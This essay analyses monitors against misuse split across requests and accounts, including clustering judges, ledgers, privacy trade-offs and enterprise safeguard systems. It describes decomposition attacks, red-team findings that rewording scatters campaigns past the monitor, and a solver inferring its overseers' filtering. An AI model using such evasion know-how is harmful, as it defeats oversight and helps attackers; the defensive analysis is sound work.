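The researchers built a detector that gives every request a suspicion score and keeps each user's 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the saved ones and judges whether the user is trying to cause harm. If it decides that they are, the provider refuses their later requests.

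The tests used simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. On the same scale as before, where 0.5 is chance, the saved requests raised the retrained Llama Guard's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but they raised the score of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The saved requests were therefore much more useful to a model that could reason about what they had in common. Large numbers of harmless requests could still sharply raise the false-alarm rate of every detector tested.

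Saving thirty requests per user keeps far less data than a full log, which should appeal to anyone serious about data minimisation. But the detector can reliably save a piece only if it looks more suspicious than the user's other requests. If the burglar's three problems score no higher than average among 400 requests, the chance that all three are among the 30 saved is about 0.04%. The memory can strengthen a weak signal in the individual requests, but it can't do much without one.

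The argument for keeping and linking requests also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one user. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, by Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025), studies tasks split up within a single conversation, which avoid that problem. Such attempts are easier to catch. In a 2026 test by Brown and colleagues, an ordinary monitor that could see the whole conversation caught nearly every one. A provider can run that kind of monitor and delete the conversation when it ends, so supporters of keeping no record have no reason to object to the monitor.

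### Matching requests from different accounts

The same ordinary monitor caught only about 20% of attacks split across separate conversations. In these tests, a weaker model divided a task among agents running on a stronger model, GPT-5.2, and no agent saw the whole task. The weaker model could not solve any of ten hard security exercises by itself, but it solved 37 to 40% of them with the agents' help.

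Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that compares conversations from different accounts. It handles each new request in four steps.

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request, together with the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
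3. The system compares that list with the average list of each existing cluster, which is a group of similar conversations. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If there is enough reason for suspicion, a language model acting as judge reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier entries in its cluster, and then allows or refuses it.

In symbols, if *e* is the list for the new request and *c*ⱼ is the average for cluster *j*, the system finds the cluster with the largest product *e* · *c*ⱼ. If that product is below a set threshold, the system starts a new cluster.

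The clusters save time. Comparing every new request with every stored conversation would be too slow for live traffic, and regrouping all the conversations each time would be slower still. If a provider has a million stored conversations in ten thousand clusters, it can find the right cluster with ten thousand comparisons instead of a million.

The judge is the expensive part to run, so the system calls it only when a new request is suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or when a cluster has collected several moderately suspicious entries whose combined scores pass a threshold. The second trigger lets the system react to requests that would each have passed alone. The researchers instruct the judge to give much more weight to a pattern across sessions than to repetition within one. For about 99% of requests, the process adds almost no delay.

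To test the monitor, the researchers hid attacks on security exercises among ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations. They counted an attack campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. Recall is the share of campaigns caught. They counted a harmless conversation as a false alarm if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-alarm rate |
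|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Compares accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Compares accounts, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Compares accounts, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |

At the strict setting, comparing accounts catches about a fifth more campaigns with the same number of false alarms. At the looser setting, it catches as many campaigns with less than half the false alarms. It also catches them about 30% earlier. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large, and they say the monitor does not solve the problem.

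Counting a single refusal as catching the attacker also overstates the result. The attacker may still have the answers to earlier requests, and can carry on unless the provider does something more, such as closing the accounts. On the other hand, the judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and a stronger model might do better.

The researchers also had six people with full knowledge of how the monitor worked attack successive versions of it for two months. They found that changes of wording could scatter one campaign over neighbouring clusters and delay the judge's review, and that ambiguous entries could linger in a cluster and cause false alarms. The final version checks several related clusters at once and removes duplicate entries, partly to address these problems.

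The monitor was also unexpectedly good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variations of the same trick across sessions, even when they change accounts. This supports Anthropic's point about repeated attempts and goes further than counting blocked requests per account, since that count would restart from zero with every new account.

The monitor groups requests by similarity, so it works when the pieces of a task share traces of their common purpose. The parts of an attack on one computer system may well share such traces, but the burglar's three problems have little in common. The monitor would group the readings with requests from utilities, the route with requests from couriers, and the schedule with requests from rota planners, so the judge would never see all three together. A monitor that compared only the formal problems sent to the solver would have even less evidence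 for linking them, because the translator has removed most of the wording that might connect them. In a two-model system, a provider that wants to link requests therefore has to keep what users said to the translator, which is also the text that most needs protecting for users' privacy.

### What a 1.47% false-alarm rate means

Even a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would affect many harmless conversations at a large provider. In every million of them, the monitor would wrongly refuse something in 14,700.

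Whether that is acceptable depends on how many real campaigns are hidden in the same traffic, which nobody knows. The next table covers several possible numbers, using the strict setting from the test with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one.

| Campaigns among a million harmless conversations | Caught by comparing accounts, on average | Caught one conversation at a time, on average | Harmless conversations refused per campaign caught by comparing accounts |
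|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 658 | 550 | 22 |
| 100 | 66 | 55 | 223 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 5.5 | about 2,200 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.55 | about 22,000 |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. Only the rarity of real campaigns changes, and the rarer they are, the more likely an alarm is to be false. If there are ten campaigns in a million conversations, the provider would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.007% to flag only ten harmless conversations for each campaign caught. The rate in the test was more than 200 times higher.

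These figures probably overstate how well the monitor would work in practice, because its performance worsens as harmless traffic grows. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it could catch 87.2% of campaigns at a false-alarm rate of 3.09%. With 100, it could catch 85.0% at a rate of 4.30%. Real traffic probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

The false alarms would also fall unevenly. The harmless conversations in the test were mostly routine coding and web tasks, which look quite different from an attack. Requests from people who defend computer systems for a living look much more like attacks, and the researchers warn in their instructions to the judge that their policy can block legitimate defensive work. Someone planning a holiday might therefore never see a refusal, while a security company could see a false-alarm rate many times higher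 than 1.47%.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with a group it already had reason to suspect. It searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### What another round of review can repair

The judge in Brown and colleagues' monitor already checks each alarm before anyone acts on it, and 1.47% is the rate after that check. Any improvement would have to come from a further check by a stronger model or a human reviewer, for example.

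Suppose this reviewer dismisses 99% of the false alarms and upholds 95% of the correct ones. Wrongly refused conversations then fall from 14,700 to 147, and recall falls from 65.8% to 62.5%. With ten campaigns in the million, the provider wrongly refuses about 24 conversations for each campaign it catches, down from about 2,200.

A reviewer can't recover the third of campaigns that never raised an alarm, but a good reviewer lets the provider make the first stages more sensitive. At the looser setting, the monitor catches 85.0% of campaigns and produces 43,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. After the same review, only 430 of those false alarms remain, and the system still catches about 81% of campaigns. On paper, this is much better than using the monitor alone.

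The weak point is the assumption that the reviewer can recognise 99% of the false alarms. Some alarms come from careless reading, or from a cluster that mixes unrelated customers, and a better reader will clear those up. Others come from requests that are the same as an attacker's. However carefully a reviewer reads a utility's requests about gaps, routes and schedules, they can't tell from the requests alone that a utility sent them. They need other information, usually about who the customer is. Anthropic can already require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail. A utility can pass that check easily, but an honest user with a good reason to stay anonymous has to give up their anonymity.

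Review also takes time. At five minutes per alarm, human reviewers would need 1,225 hours to check 14,700 false alarms, and nearly 3,600 hours to check 43,000. Meanwhile, the provider must either delay thousands of harmless users or let the suspicious requests through, and the 2025 espionage campaign at times sent several requests a second. Human review is therefore better suited to deciding whether to close an account than whether to answer a request.

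False alarms also reduce the privacy of users whose conversations are wrongly flagged. A reviewer reads each harmless conversation, and possibly those of other customers in the same cluster. A more sensitive monitor leads to more of these reviews, even if the user never notices a refusal. Flags can also prolong storage. If Anthropic's systems raised false alarms at the rate in this test, the October wording of its rule would let it keep 14,700 of every million harmless conversations beyond the 30-day deadline.

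A provider can reduce the number of human readers by using a model as the reviewer. The most capable model available would probably make the fewest mistakes, but in a two-model system that model is the solver. Reviewing would expose it to users' original wording and to what its overseers find suspicious, which its designers were trying to withhold. A provider that wants to keep this information from the solver has to use a different model as the reviewer, and accept more mistakes if that model is weaker.

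## Keeping the record with the translator alone

To link requests, a provider needs the words users typed, but it must keep them from the solver. In the two-model design, the translator already reads those words. One compromise is to let the translator keep the record while the solver keeps nothing after each episode.

The procedure below is inferred from the aims of the two-model proposals, and the burglar's details are invented. The procedure's central ledger comes from Sun and colleagues, who tested ledgers as a defence for ordinary language-model services.

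### How the translator handles a request

1. The translator reads the request and writes it as a formal problem.
2. It labels the problem with what a correct answer would enable, such as "find when buildings are empty".
3. It adds the label provisionally to that user's ledger, which lists the pieces the user already has.
4. It compares the ledger with a list of harmful tasks and the pieces each one needs. If the new piece would complete a task, it refuses the request and removes the label.
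5. Otherwise it sends the solver the bare problem in a fresh episode, without the label, the user's name or anything from the ledger.
6. The solver returns an answer and the episode ends. The translator puts the answer into ordinary language and keeps the label with its date.

Suppose the user's ledger is the set *L*, the new answer would provide the set of pieces *C*, and a harmful task *h* needs the set *I*ₕ. The translator refuses if *L* and *C* together contain all of *I*ₕ for any task *h* on the list.

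The translator should remove the label after a refusal. Otherwise, the burglar's ledger entry would look complete, and the translator would refuse every later route request from that account, however ordinary. Sun and colleagues likewise count a piece only when the service releases the answer, because nobody can use an answer they never received.

With one account, the burglar's three requests go like this.

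| Request | Ledger beforehand | Pieces if answered | Decision | What the solver receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Empty | 1 of 3 | Allow | A series of numbers and a definition of a gap |
| Route | Gaps | 2 of 3 | Allow | A table of distances |
| Schedule | Gaps, route | 3 of 3 | Refuse | Nothing |

The burglar still gets two of the three answers, and could probably work out the schedule by hand. A record is more useful when every answer is hard to get elsewhere.

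A utility that sends repair crews to its customers would get the same refusal. But the translator talks to people, so it can ask the utility what the schedule is for or ask it to prove its identity. The translator can record that conversation in the ledger without passing any of it to the solver.

### Labelling what an answer enables

A ledger of harm ratings would not catch a split-up task, because each piece looks harmless on its own. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software). Three guard models, which screen text for harm, rated about 97% of the pieces of these tasks benign when they saw each piece without its neighbours. The translator therefore has to record what an answer enables, whether or not it looks harmful.

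Models can recognize requests for individual pieces fairly well. Sun and colleagues tested eight scoring methods, and five distinguished requests for pieces on their list from ordinary traffic with scores between 0.97 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Judging whether several pieces add up to a harmful task was much harder. A language model that read small sets of requests scored 0.76, and catching every set that completed a task would have meant wrongly flagging 48% of the others.

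An explicit list of tasks and their pieces makes that judgement unnecessary, because checking a list is simple. But someone has to write the list, and the ledger will miss any harmful task left off it. Sun and colleagues worked with a fixed catalogue of programming tasks that they had already broken into pieces. A translator serving the public would have no such catalogue for most requests.

The translator also has to refuse at the right moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In each harmful transcript, they marked the stretch between when the agent first committed to something harmful and the action that achieved the harmful goal. A monitor got credit only if its first warning fell within that stretch. The best-performing type scored 0.95 at telling harmful split-up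 tasks from harmless ones, but every monitor was poor at finding the right moment.

This is discouraging for a ledger, since a warning after the last answer has gone out is too late, and a warning on the first request blocks ordinary users. The translator also has less information than those monitors, which could read what the agent was doing. It has to decide before the solver has produced anything.

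### When the solver stays ignorant

The computer security concept of noninterference gives a precise way to state what the solver must not learn. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it to mean that the actions of one group of a system's users have no effect on what another group sees.

Their test checks whether deleting one group's actions changes what a second group sees. Let *w* be any sequence of user actions, and let *p*(*w*) be the same sequence without the first group's actions. The first group does not interfere with the second if, for every *w*, the second group's view is the same after *w* as after *p*(*w*).

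If the users are one group and the solver is the other, this rule forbids the solver from doing any work, because deleting the users' requests would change what it sees by leaving it without problems to solve. Goguen and Meseguer's looser policy, channel control, lets two groups affect each other only through a named set of commands. Here the set would contain one command, which submits a bare problem. Everything else a user does, from logging in to complaining about an answer, must not affect what the solver sees.

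The rest of this argument applies their definition to the translator, which they did not consider. Let *V*(*x*, *u*, *L*) be everything the solver sees during an episode in which user *u*, whose ledger is *L*, submits problem *x*. The solver stays ignorant of who is asking if

*V*(*x*, *u*, *L*) = *V*(*x*, *u*′, *L*′)

for every problem *x*, any two users, and any two ledgers that the translator would allow. If a courier with an empty ledger and a burglar with one entry submit the same table of distances, the two episodes must look identical to the solver.

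The translator's refusals depend on the ledger, but they don't break this condition. Goguen and Meseguer also define a conditional form of noninterference, in which a user's command must have no effect if the system's history does not authorise it. A refused request fits this form because it starts no episode, so the solver receives nothing. A solver with no memory of earlier episodes can't detect that one is missing.

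A solver with access to the rules could still infer that the translator had allowed the problem it received, but this reveals very little. If one schedule request in a thousand comes from someone who already has the other two pieces, learning that this request is not one of them provides about 0.0014 bits of information.

A much larger leak could come from how the translator writes the problem. It can list 20 points in any of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so the order alone can carry 61 bits, while 33 bits are enough to single out any living person. The translator might leak information this way by accident, for example by always listing a regular customer's depot first. A simple program between the two models can prevent this by shuffling the points at random, replacing their names with numbers, and reversing both changes when the answer comes back. The translator must also ignore the ledger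 when it writes the problem. If it rounded the distances for users it found slightly suspicious, the solver would receive a hint about them.

Noninterference only keeps the user's identity from the solver. The problem itself can still contain hints about people, and limiting those hints depends on what the translator sends through the permitted channel.

### Training on the problems that got through

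In Goguen and Meseguer's definition, the system starts in a fixed initial state. If engineers later train the solver on the problems it has received, they change the starting state of every new episode. The solver's behaviour then depends on what earlier users asked and on which of their requests the translator refused, so the condition fails even if the solver stores nothing between episodes.

Such training data can teach the solver something about what its overseers find suspicious, even if every problem in it is harmless and anonymous. Suppose that 5% of the scheduling problems people submit involve working around the hours when many separate buildings are empty, and that the translator refuses four-fifths of them. These problems then make up only about 1% of the scheduling problems that reach the solver. A solver that could estimate from other sources how common they are would detect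 the shortage, and could infer that someone was filtering them out.

Shuffling the training data would not hide this, because the information is in the proportions. The safer course is to train the solver on problems that a program generates, or on a collection that engineers fixed before any users arrived. The translator's ledger would then have no effect on the solver's training. A company would give up some very useful data by following that rule. (Shared hardware can also carry information between episodes, which a diagram of the two models would not show.)

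### Auditors who keep the history

Goguen and Meseguer set aside fault tolerance and two problems that are central here. One is user authentication, which would have to deal with a burglar who has three accounts. The other is what they call the aggregation problem, in which someone works out forbidden information from answers they were allowed to have.

Database researchers have studied the aggregation problem for decades. An organisation may want to publish statistics from confidential records, such as a census, without revealing anyone's record. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, in *Secure Databases*, studied how users can still uncover individual records by combining the answers to a series of questions. Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, stated explicitly that no sequence of questions should be enough to infer protected information about any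 individual.

One defence is a query auditor, which records past questions and answers and refuses a new question if its answer, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal something protected. The translator does much the same job with its ledger.

A database auditor protects a fixed set of values, so it can often calculate exactly what a set of answers reveals. The translator, however, is trying to prevent someone from gaining an ability, and no formula can determine when a person has one. The translator's designers can therefore use the database results as warnings, but not as proof that its ledger will work.

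Refusals can give away the secret. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, include an example with three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest and is refused. The auditor refuses only if the answer would reveal one of the numbers for certain, which here happens only if all three are 5, so the user can work out all three from the refusal.

The auditor made this mistake because it looked at the true answer before deciding. Shmatikov takes the solution from Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim's *Simulatable Auditing* (2005), in which the auditor decides using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. The user knows all of those, so they could in principle predict a refusal, which therefore reveals nothing new about the data. This makes the auditor more cautious. After giving out the sum, it has to refuse to give the largest number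 even if the three numbers are 3, 4 and 8 and answering would have been safe.

The translator could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it let the solver look for gaps in the readings, then withheld the answer only if a building turned out to be empty every weekday. A burglar could infer from the refusal that the building was empty. The procedure above avoids this because the translator decides whether to refuse before the episode starts, using only the request and the user's own ledger. As in the database case, this means it sometimes refuses requests whose answers would have been useless to a burglar.

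A user can still learn about the rules from a refusal. The burglar learns that the translator treats gaps, a route and a schedule as a dangerous combination. Simulatable auditing doesn't prevent this, because it protects the data and assumes that everyone already knows the rules.

### A budget that everyone shares

Keeping a separate history for each user doesn't work against people who cooperate, or against one person with several accounts. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* examines services that answer questions by searching a customer's documents and limit how much each account can learn about those documents. When accounts coordinate, the amount they can learn grows with the square root of their number, so a hundred accounts can learn about ten times the limit for one.

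The burglar needs only three accounts, one for each request. Each account's ledger would hold one entry, so the translator would allow all three requests. Sun and colleagues found that keeping a separate ledger for each apparent user fails completely when someone uses fresh identities.

Database researchers address this with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer. The noise has to be large enough that changing any one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. Here ε measures how much an answer could reveal about one person, and *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020) calls it the privacy loss budget. In the simplest accounting, the losses from separate answers add up, and the database stops answering when the total reaches a limit.

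If the budget belongs to the database and every user draws on it, a user gains nothing by pretending to be several people, because ten accounts use up the same budget that one would. The drawback is that honest users have less of it left. Suppose a database of 100,000 people has a total budget of 1, and users ask what share of those people have some property. If each answer uses 0.01 of the budget, the database can answer 100 questions in total, with an average error of 0.1 percentage points. To answer 10,000 questions, it can use only 0.0001 on each, and the average error rises to 10 percentage points.

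Cleverer methods can answer many more questions within the same budget, but they need a memory of earlier questions. Dwork, Naor and Vadhan (2012) proved in *The Privacy of the Analyst and The Power of the State* that a database of *n* people can give useful, private answers to at most about *n*² such questions if it handles each one independently. A system whose answers can depend on earlier questions can handle exponentially many. But the shared memory can reveal one user's questions to another, even if the people who run the database are trustworthy.

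A translator with one ledger for all its users would have this problem too. Suppose a courier opens a new account, asks for a route around a particular street, and is refused. The courier has asked for nothing else, so the refusal must mean that other people have already asked for the gaps and the schedule. Dwork and colleagues mention that police have reason to hide their questions, since the questions can alert criminals to an investigation. If detectives were studying break-ins on the same street, their requests could cause a burglar's first request to be refused and so warn the burglar.

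Hsu, Roth and Ullman (2012), in *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation*, showed how a database can hide its users' questions from each other, even if all the other users work together or open false accounts. Protecting the data already makes answers less accurate. Hiding any one question adds almost no further error, but hiding everything a user asks adds more. For a million records, ignoring constants and slowly growing terms, their error bounds are roughly 0.001 for one question and 0.01 for all of a user's questions.

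The same method would stop a shared ledger from reliably catching requests split across accounts, which follows from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose the translator randomises its refusals so that one account's history can change another account's chance of refusal by at most a factor of *e*, which is the guarantee with ε = 1, and that it would refuse the burglar's third request 1% of the time without the other two accounts. With those accounts in the ledger, it can refuse at most *e*² × 1%, or about 7.4%, of the time, so the burglar gets the last piece at least 92% of the time. A refusal that reliably responds to what other accounts asked will also reveal something about what they asked.

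The translator can't add noise to its answers either, because a route that is 10% too long is of little use to a courier firm but still good enough for a burglar. That leaves a strict shared ledger, which refuses a piece to everyone once other people have the rest of the set. By the end of the first morning, utilities would have asked about gaps and couriers about routes, so nobody could get a schedule after that. Sun and colleagues found a less extreme version of this problem when they tested an exact ledger shared by all users. It stopped every attack but refused 22% to 25% of harmless requests for the same pieces.

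### What to keep, and for how long

The designers of a ledger must choose what each entry contains. The table compares three options, using the burglar's ledger just before the request for a schedule. The comparison is an inference from the design.

| What the translator keeps | The burglar's ledger | What the translator can do with it | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Both requests, with the readings and addresses | Check for combinations, compare the places involved, and apply new labels later | Everything the user typed |
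| Dated labels | "Find when buildings are empty", day 1; "plan a route", day 11 | Check for combinations and delete old entries | A dated list of abilities under the user's name |
| Counters | Gaps: 1; routes: 1 | Check for combinations | Totals for each ability |

Keeping the full text is most useful when the list of harmful tasks changes. If someone adds a task on day 15, the translator can go back through the text and label pieces that matched no task on day 1. Those pieces would be lost if it had kept only labels or counters.

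A longer text record doesn't necessarily help a monitor, though. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues on an AI agent that spread a hidden task over several software changes. Monitors that simply saw more of the history missed the task, while one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. They also cite Arike and colleagues, who found that monitors often do better when they see less.

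Counters are the most private option, but a plain counter has no dates, so it doesn't show which requests are old enough to forget. A separate counter for each day solves this, but is nearly the same as a list of dated labels.

Labels can also be unfair to people. A note that someone wanted to "find when buildings are empty" looks worse than the original request from an engineer trying to save on heating. Even so, dated labels seem the best choice for most requests. They contain enough information for the ledger check and far less than the full text, which also suits the legal principle of data minimisation.

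The other choice is how long to keep each entry. Suppose the burglar spreads the three requests over twenty days, or leaves twenty days between requests.

| Days of the requests | Earlier pieces left on the last day, 14-day window | Earlier pieces left on the last day, 30-day window | Shortest window that catches all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 11 and 21 | 1, so the translator allows the request | 2, so the translator refuses it | 20 days |
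| 1, 21 and 41 | 0, so the translator allows the request | 1, so the translator allows the request | 40 days |

The window has to cover the whole time from the first piece to the last, so a 30-day window fails in the second case even though consecutive requests are never more than twenty days apart. Tasks with more pieces need longer windows. The split-up tasks that Pramod and colleagues used had between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven. Those tasks took place within single conversations, but if the requests came twenty days apart, seven would need a 120-day window and thirteen would need a 240-day window.

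A longer window exposes more of every other user's history. Someone who makes ten requests a day has 140 entries in a 14-day ledger and 300 in a 30-day one. A longer window also produces more false alarms, because an honest user has more time to make a suspicious combination of requests by chance.

The translator could instead keep a piece until thirty days have passed without another piece of the same task. That rule would catch the burglar in both cases and still let most entries expire. It would be hard on the utility, whose entries would never expire because it asks about gaps and routes every week. An attacker could also evade the rule by waiting thirty-one days between pieces.

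### Problems the translator's ledger doesn't solve

This design can achieve solver ignorance without protecting user privacy. The translator reads every request and now keeps a record under the user's name or account. Whoever runs the translator can read that record. Keeping only labels reduces what the record reveals, but the translator still has to link labels that belong to the same person.

A second difficulty arises if several translators serve the same solver. A bank, a hospital and a phone app might each run their own translator and keep their own ledger. A burglar with access to all three could send one request through each, and each ledger would show only one harmless piece. The solver would receive all three problems, but its designers built it so that it can't connect them.

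Dwork and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to divide a private database's work among several servers. The servers must either share information about the questions they receive or answer only a limited number in total. The proof covers databases and does not carry over to translators, but the choice looks much the same. If the translators share their ledgers, a bank and a hospital exchange records of what their customers asked. If they don't, each must either refuse more requests on weaker evidence or accept that some split-up tasks will get through.

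The design also puts a lot of trust in the translator, the part that models people. It decides what the solver receives, judges what each answer would enable, and decides who may have it. The burglar talks to it directly and has a reason to mislead it. The translator is also the weaker of the two models, so it may not understand what an answer from the solver would make possible. And if it had goals its designers didn't intend, it would have a detailed record of its users and control over their access to a more powerful system.

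Goguen and Meseguer thought it was needlessly dangerous to declare one component a "trusted process" and let it break the rules that apply to everything else, a common practice in computer security. They wanted designers to write precise rules for how such a component may interact with the rest of the system, and then verify that it follows them.

Some of the translator's duties suit that approach. A simple program can check that the translator sends the solver only problems in the permitted format, and engineers can make it impossible for the ledger to reach the solver's training data. The labels are much harder to check, because no fixed rule can establish what an answer would enable someone to do. An inspector would have to compare a sample of labels with the original requests, so the translator would need to keep at least some of the text for someone else to read.

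## Keeping the record with the customer while the provider's software scans it

If the translator's record needs another reader, that reader could be a program, and the record could be stored on machines the provider doesn't own. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a system like this for business customers. The customer stores its own conversations, and the provider's software scans them for signs of misuse spread over many requests. Both systems serve ordinary language models, with no translator or solver, but they are the closest examples of this arrangement in commercial use.

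### From the 30-day rule to customer storage

Businesses objected to letting a provider keep their conversations, as Anthropic's 30-day rule required, and both systems are meant to address that objection. On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it said would let it keep offering zero data retention while looking for patterns across requests. Axios reported that early customers were already testing it.

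Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), announced alongside its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models. Anthropic no longer holds the record itself, but customers must still store data for its systems to monitor, as the technology news site The Stack points out. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the company as backing away from its rule after pushback from enterprises.

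EFS wasn't ready in September, so until it was, eligible customers got ordinary zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The public beta had begun by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). So for about twelve weeks, Anthropic had no stored conversations from these customers to compare, although it had written in the same announcement that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it was not sufficient. Presumably it thought that customers it had approved posed little risk for a few months. That is reasonable, but it weakens the argument that a provider needs everyone's records.

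OpenAI had planned to start its own rollout in September and to publish a technical white paper. It now lists PSP among the data controls in its developer documentation and refers customers to the white paper and a set-up guide.

### What happens to a request

Banks helped design Anthropic's system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Scott DePasquale, who runs the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Eight of its members spent months with Anthropic working out who would hold the data, who would hold the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data.

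Suppose the burglar works for an electricity company and sends all three requests through the company's account over two weeks. Suppose also that the monitoring software looks for burglary, though in reality it probably doesn't. Under EFS, the requests would go through these steps.

1. The model answers each request as usual. Filters that judge single requests still run, and all three requests pass.
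2. The prompts and answers go to cloud storage that the electricity company controls, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic calls this material "Sealed Safety Data". Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
3. Anthropic's software reads a rolling window of this traffic and looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, or signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details.
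4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The electricity company's security staff can collect it from their storage or through a programming interface, and can load it into the software they already use for security alerts.
5. The staff look up the original conversations in their own storage and decide what to do about the employee.

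Customers can separately choose to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, so not every customer will have all of these protections. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves that company's systems.

OpenAI's system begins in much the same way, with software that examines related interactions. When the software finds a risk, it sends the customer the full alert but sends OpenAI only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to take action against the customer. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can investigate it using its own records, then choose whether to show any of them to OpenAI.

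| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | The customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer, if it chooses to |
| What reads the text | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud company's |
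| Over what period | "Related interactions", with no length in the preview | A "rolling window", with no length in the announcement |
| What the provider's staff receive | The alert's category and severity | No signal described in the announcement |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| Who reviews an alert | The customer's staff, while OpenAI considers its own response | The customer's staff |
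| Who can act on it | OpenAI and the customer | The customer, with no role for Anthropic described |
| How a customer appeals | By choosing to share relevant information | No procedure described |

The biggest difference is who can act on an alert. When OpenAI previewed its system, one analyst said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic's later design leaves more with the customer than OpenAI's does, because the customer appears to hold both the case and the alert.

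### Exceptions in the documentation

The documentation for both systems contains qualifications that matter for catching split-up tasks.

Anthropic does not exempt EFS from the rule that lets it keep flagged conversations for up to two years. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's staff can't review conversations under EFS, and that the company keeps no copies after the transfer. Both could be true if the rule applies to requests that the older filters flag before the transfer. Anthropic could then keep an openly dangerous request, while the only copy of the burglar's three harmless-looking requests would be in the customer's storage.

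When OpenAI withdraws a model from a customer's zero-retention terms, it can move the customer to "Private Retention with PSP", which keeps content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. No human reviews the content unless the law requires it. In August, OpenAI had promised that customers would control the keys to anything it stored for them, and that its staff would have no copy of those keys. If that promise covers these logs, OpenAI couldn't carry out a legally required review without the customer's help. The newer wording mentions encryption but not who has the keys.

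Private Retention may also keep too little to catch a split-up task. For one of its developer interfaces, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review, and it applies the same policy to its main interface. None of the burglar's requests would be flagged, so the software could compare them only if all three were in the sample. The chance of that would be one in a thousand if OpenAI sampled one request in ten at random, and only one in eight if it sampled half.

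### Why banks and other regulated firms wanted this

The practical case for customer storage is strong. A bank that gives a new company access to confidential data has to notify its own customers, change its contracts, and find out how the company stores and audits that data. Anthropic says many of the more than 100 customers it consulted complained about this. The bank avoids much of this work if the text stays in cloud storage it already uses. In a statement that Anthropic published, Wells Fargo describes the arrangement as keeping custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection.

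These firms also care about who reads a flagged conversation. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, market-sensitive information or reports of harmful drug reactions. Their own reviewers already have the training and clearance, while an employee of an AI company usually doesn't.

The customer's reviewers can also resolve some alerts that the provider can't. A reviewer at the electricity company can check whether the employee who sent the three requests schedules repair crews, which nobody could tell from the text alone.

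All of this shows that firms find the systems acceptable, but not that the systems work. Anthropic chose which statements to publish, and most came from companies that had helped with the design or wanted to sell services built on Claude. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether EFS catches more split-up tasks than the old filters, or as many as the 30-day log did.

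The false-alarm rate matters more to customers now that they review the alerts themselves. Either company's monitor may differ from the one that Brown and colleagues tested, but at that monitor's strict setting, a bank with 100,000 harmless conversations a month would spend about 120 hours a month reviewing false alerts, at five minutes each. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage and for each read by the software.

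### How software reads what its owner cannot see

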